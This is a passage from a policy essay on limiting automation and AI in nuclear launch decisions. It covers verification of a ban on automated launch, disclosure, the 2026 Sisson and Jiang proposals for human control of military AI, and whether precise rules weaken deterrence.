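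However, a state gains less by cheating on a ban on automated launch than on a ban on missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). A state that hid enough ten-warhead missiles might be able to disarm a rival that had complied. A hidden automatic system would still expose the rival to the risk of an accidental launch, but it would not remove the rival's ability to retaliate, and the rival would gain nothing by copying it. A ban on automation can therefore tolerate weaker verification than a ban on MIRVs.

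A ban would also work best against automatic threats that depend on publicity. A government that announced during a war that its computers would launch if the enemy crossed a line would be admitting a violation. A desperate enough government might do so anyway, but its generals could not openly plan for the threat in peacetime, and its allies would have a clear reason to object.

Secret systems sometimes become known, as Perimeter did, but leaks can come years late. A software change might also leave no purchase records like those for Perimeter's bunker.

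### Would disclosure be easier than a ban?

A government could explain how its system works without promising to change it. It could say whether a person has to act between arming the system and launching, what happens if nobody answers, and whether leaders can see warning data that no AI has processed. It could disclose all of this without revealing the location of a bunker or any code.

States have an unusual incentive to disclose automatic retaliation systems, because disclosure can help deter an attack. But a state may bluff about its system, or deny having one to look responsible. A detailed statement is still more useful than a vague one because a defector or a leaked document can more easily contradict it.

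War on the Rocks' 2026 article on Washington and China favors confidence-building measures over arms control for AI. Governments are reluctant to disclose what their AI can do or to limit a technology whose military value is still uncertain, and cheating would be hard to detect. States can also stop disclosing information. Under the Vienna Document, European states, the United States and Canada exchange information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing its own. The article points out that when a state departs from an agreed practice, the others at least get some warning.

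Even modest disclosure would be difficult today. States keep the use of AI in their nuclear forces secret to preserve an advantage over their rivals, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, also told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, so few officials are probably working on the problem.

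Disclosure is probably more achievable than a verified ban, since governments can choose how much to reveal. A ban on automating launch decisions might also be achievable without inspections, because most nuclear states already say they don't automate them. The two would work better together, since a government that promises to follow the ban can then be asked to describe the human steps in its launch process.

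### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, with proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had participated in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Reuters summarized their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which ran in The Straits Times.

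Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate.

A cyberattack that cut the links between Russia's leaders and Perimeter's bunker would help meet one of the conditions for passing launch authority to the crew. Sisson's rule would require a person to order such an attack but would not prohibit it.

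Jiang proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use the hotline to tell the other that a strange cyber operation was an accident or still under investigation.

Jiang's most useful proposal may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warned, the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. This could happen with the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed. Jiang does not claim to have solved the problem, and in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* he calls for more research on real military uses of AI to find out what such control looks like in practice.

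Chinese officials might not answer the hotline in a crisis. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who noted that they refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She said China's top leaders may take days to agree on a response, and that nobody below them wants to talk until they do. An AI incident could be over in minutes. A line that carried short standard messages, as the nuclear risk reduction centers do, might work better than one that needed a senior official to answer.

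Neither China nor the United States has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, which could negotiate on them, whereas in Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI. Both governments worry about rules that might slow their own AI development.

### Does a precise rule weaken deterrence?

A nuclear state can object that any rule precise enough to be useful would also be dangerous. If a treaty required officers in a known command post to approve every launch, an enemy would know whom to kill. If it set a minimum time for leaders to check a warning, an enemy could try to strike within that time. And if inspectors confirmed that a state had no automatic backup, an attack on its leaders might look more likely to succeed.

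The concern about exposing secrets is easier to answer, because a rule can specify what a person must do without revealing who or where that person is. Much of the American launch sequence is already public, and the United States has not lost its deterrent as a result. Britain openly acknowledges that its submarines carry letters of instruction but keeps their contents secret.

The objection that a ban could weaken deterrence is stronger for a state like Russia, because giving up an automatic backup could significantly lower its chance of retaliating. Russia would have reason to refuse a ban, or to cheat on one, until it had more command posts and communication links that could survive an attack. North Korea, with its much smaller force, has even more reason to refuse.
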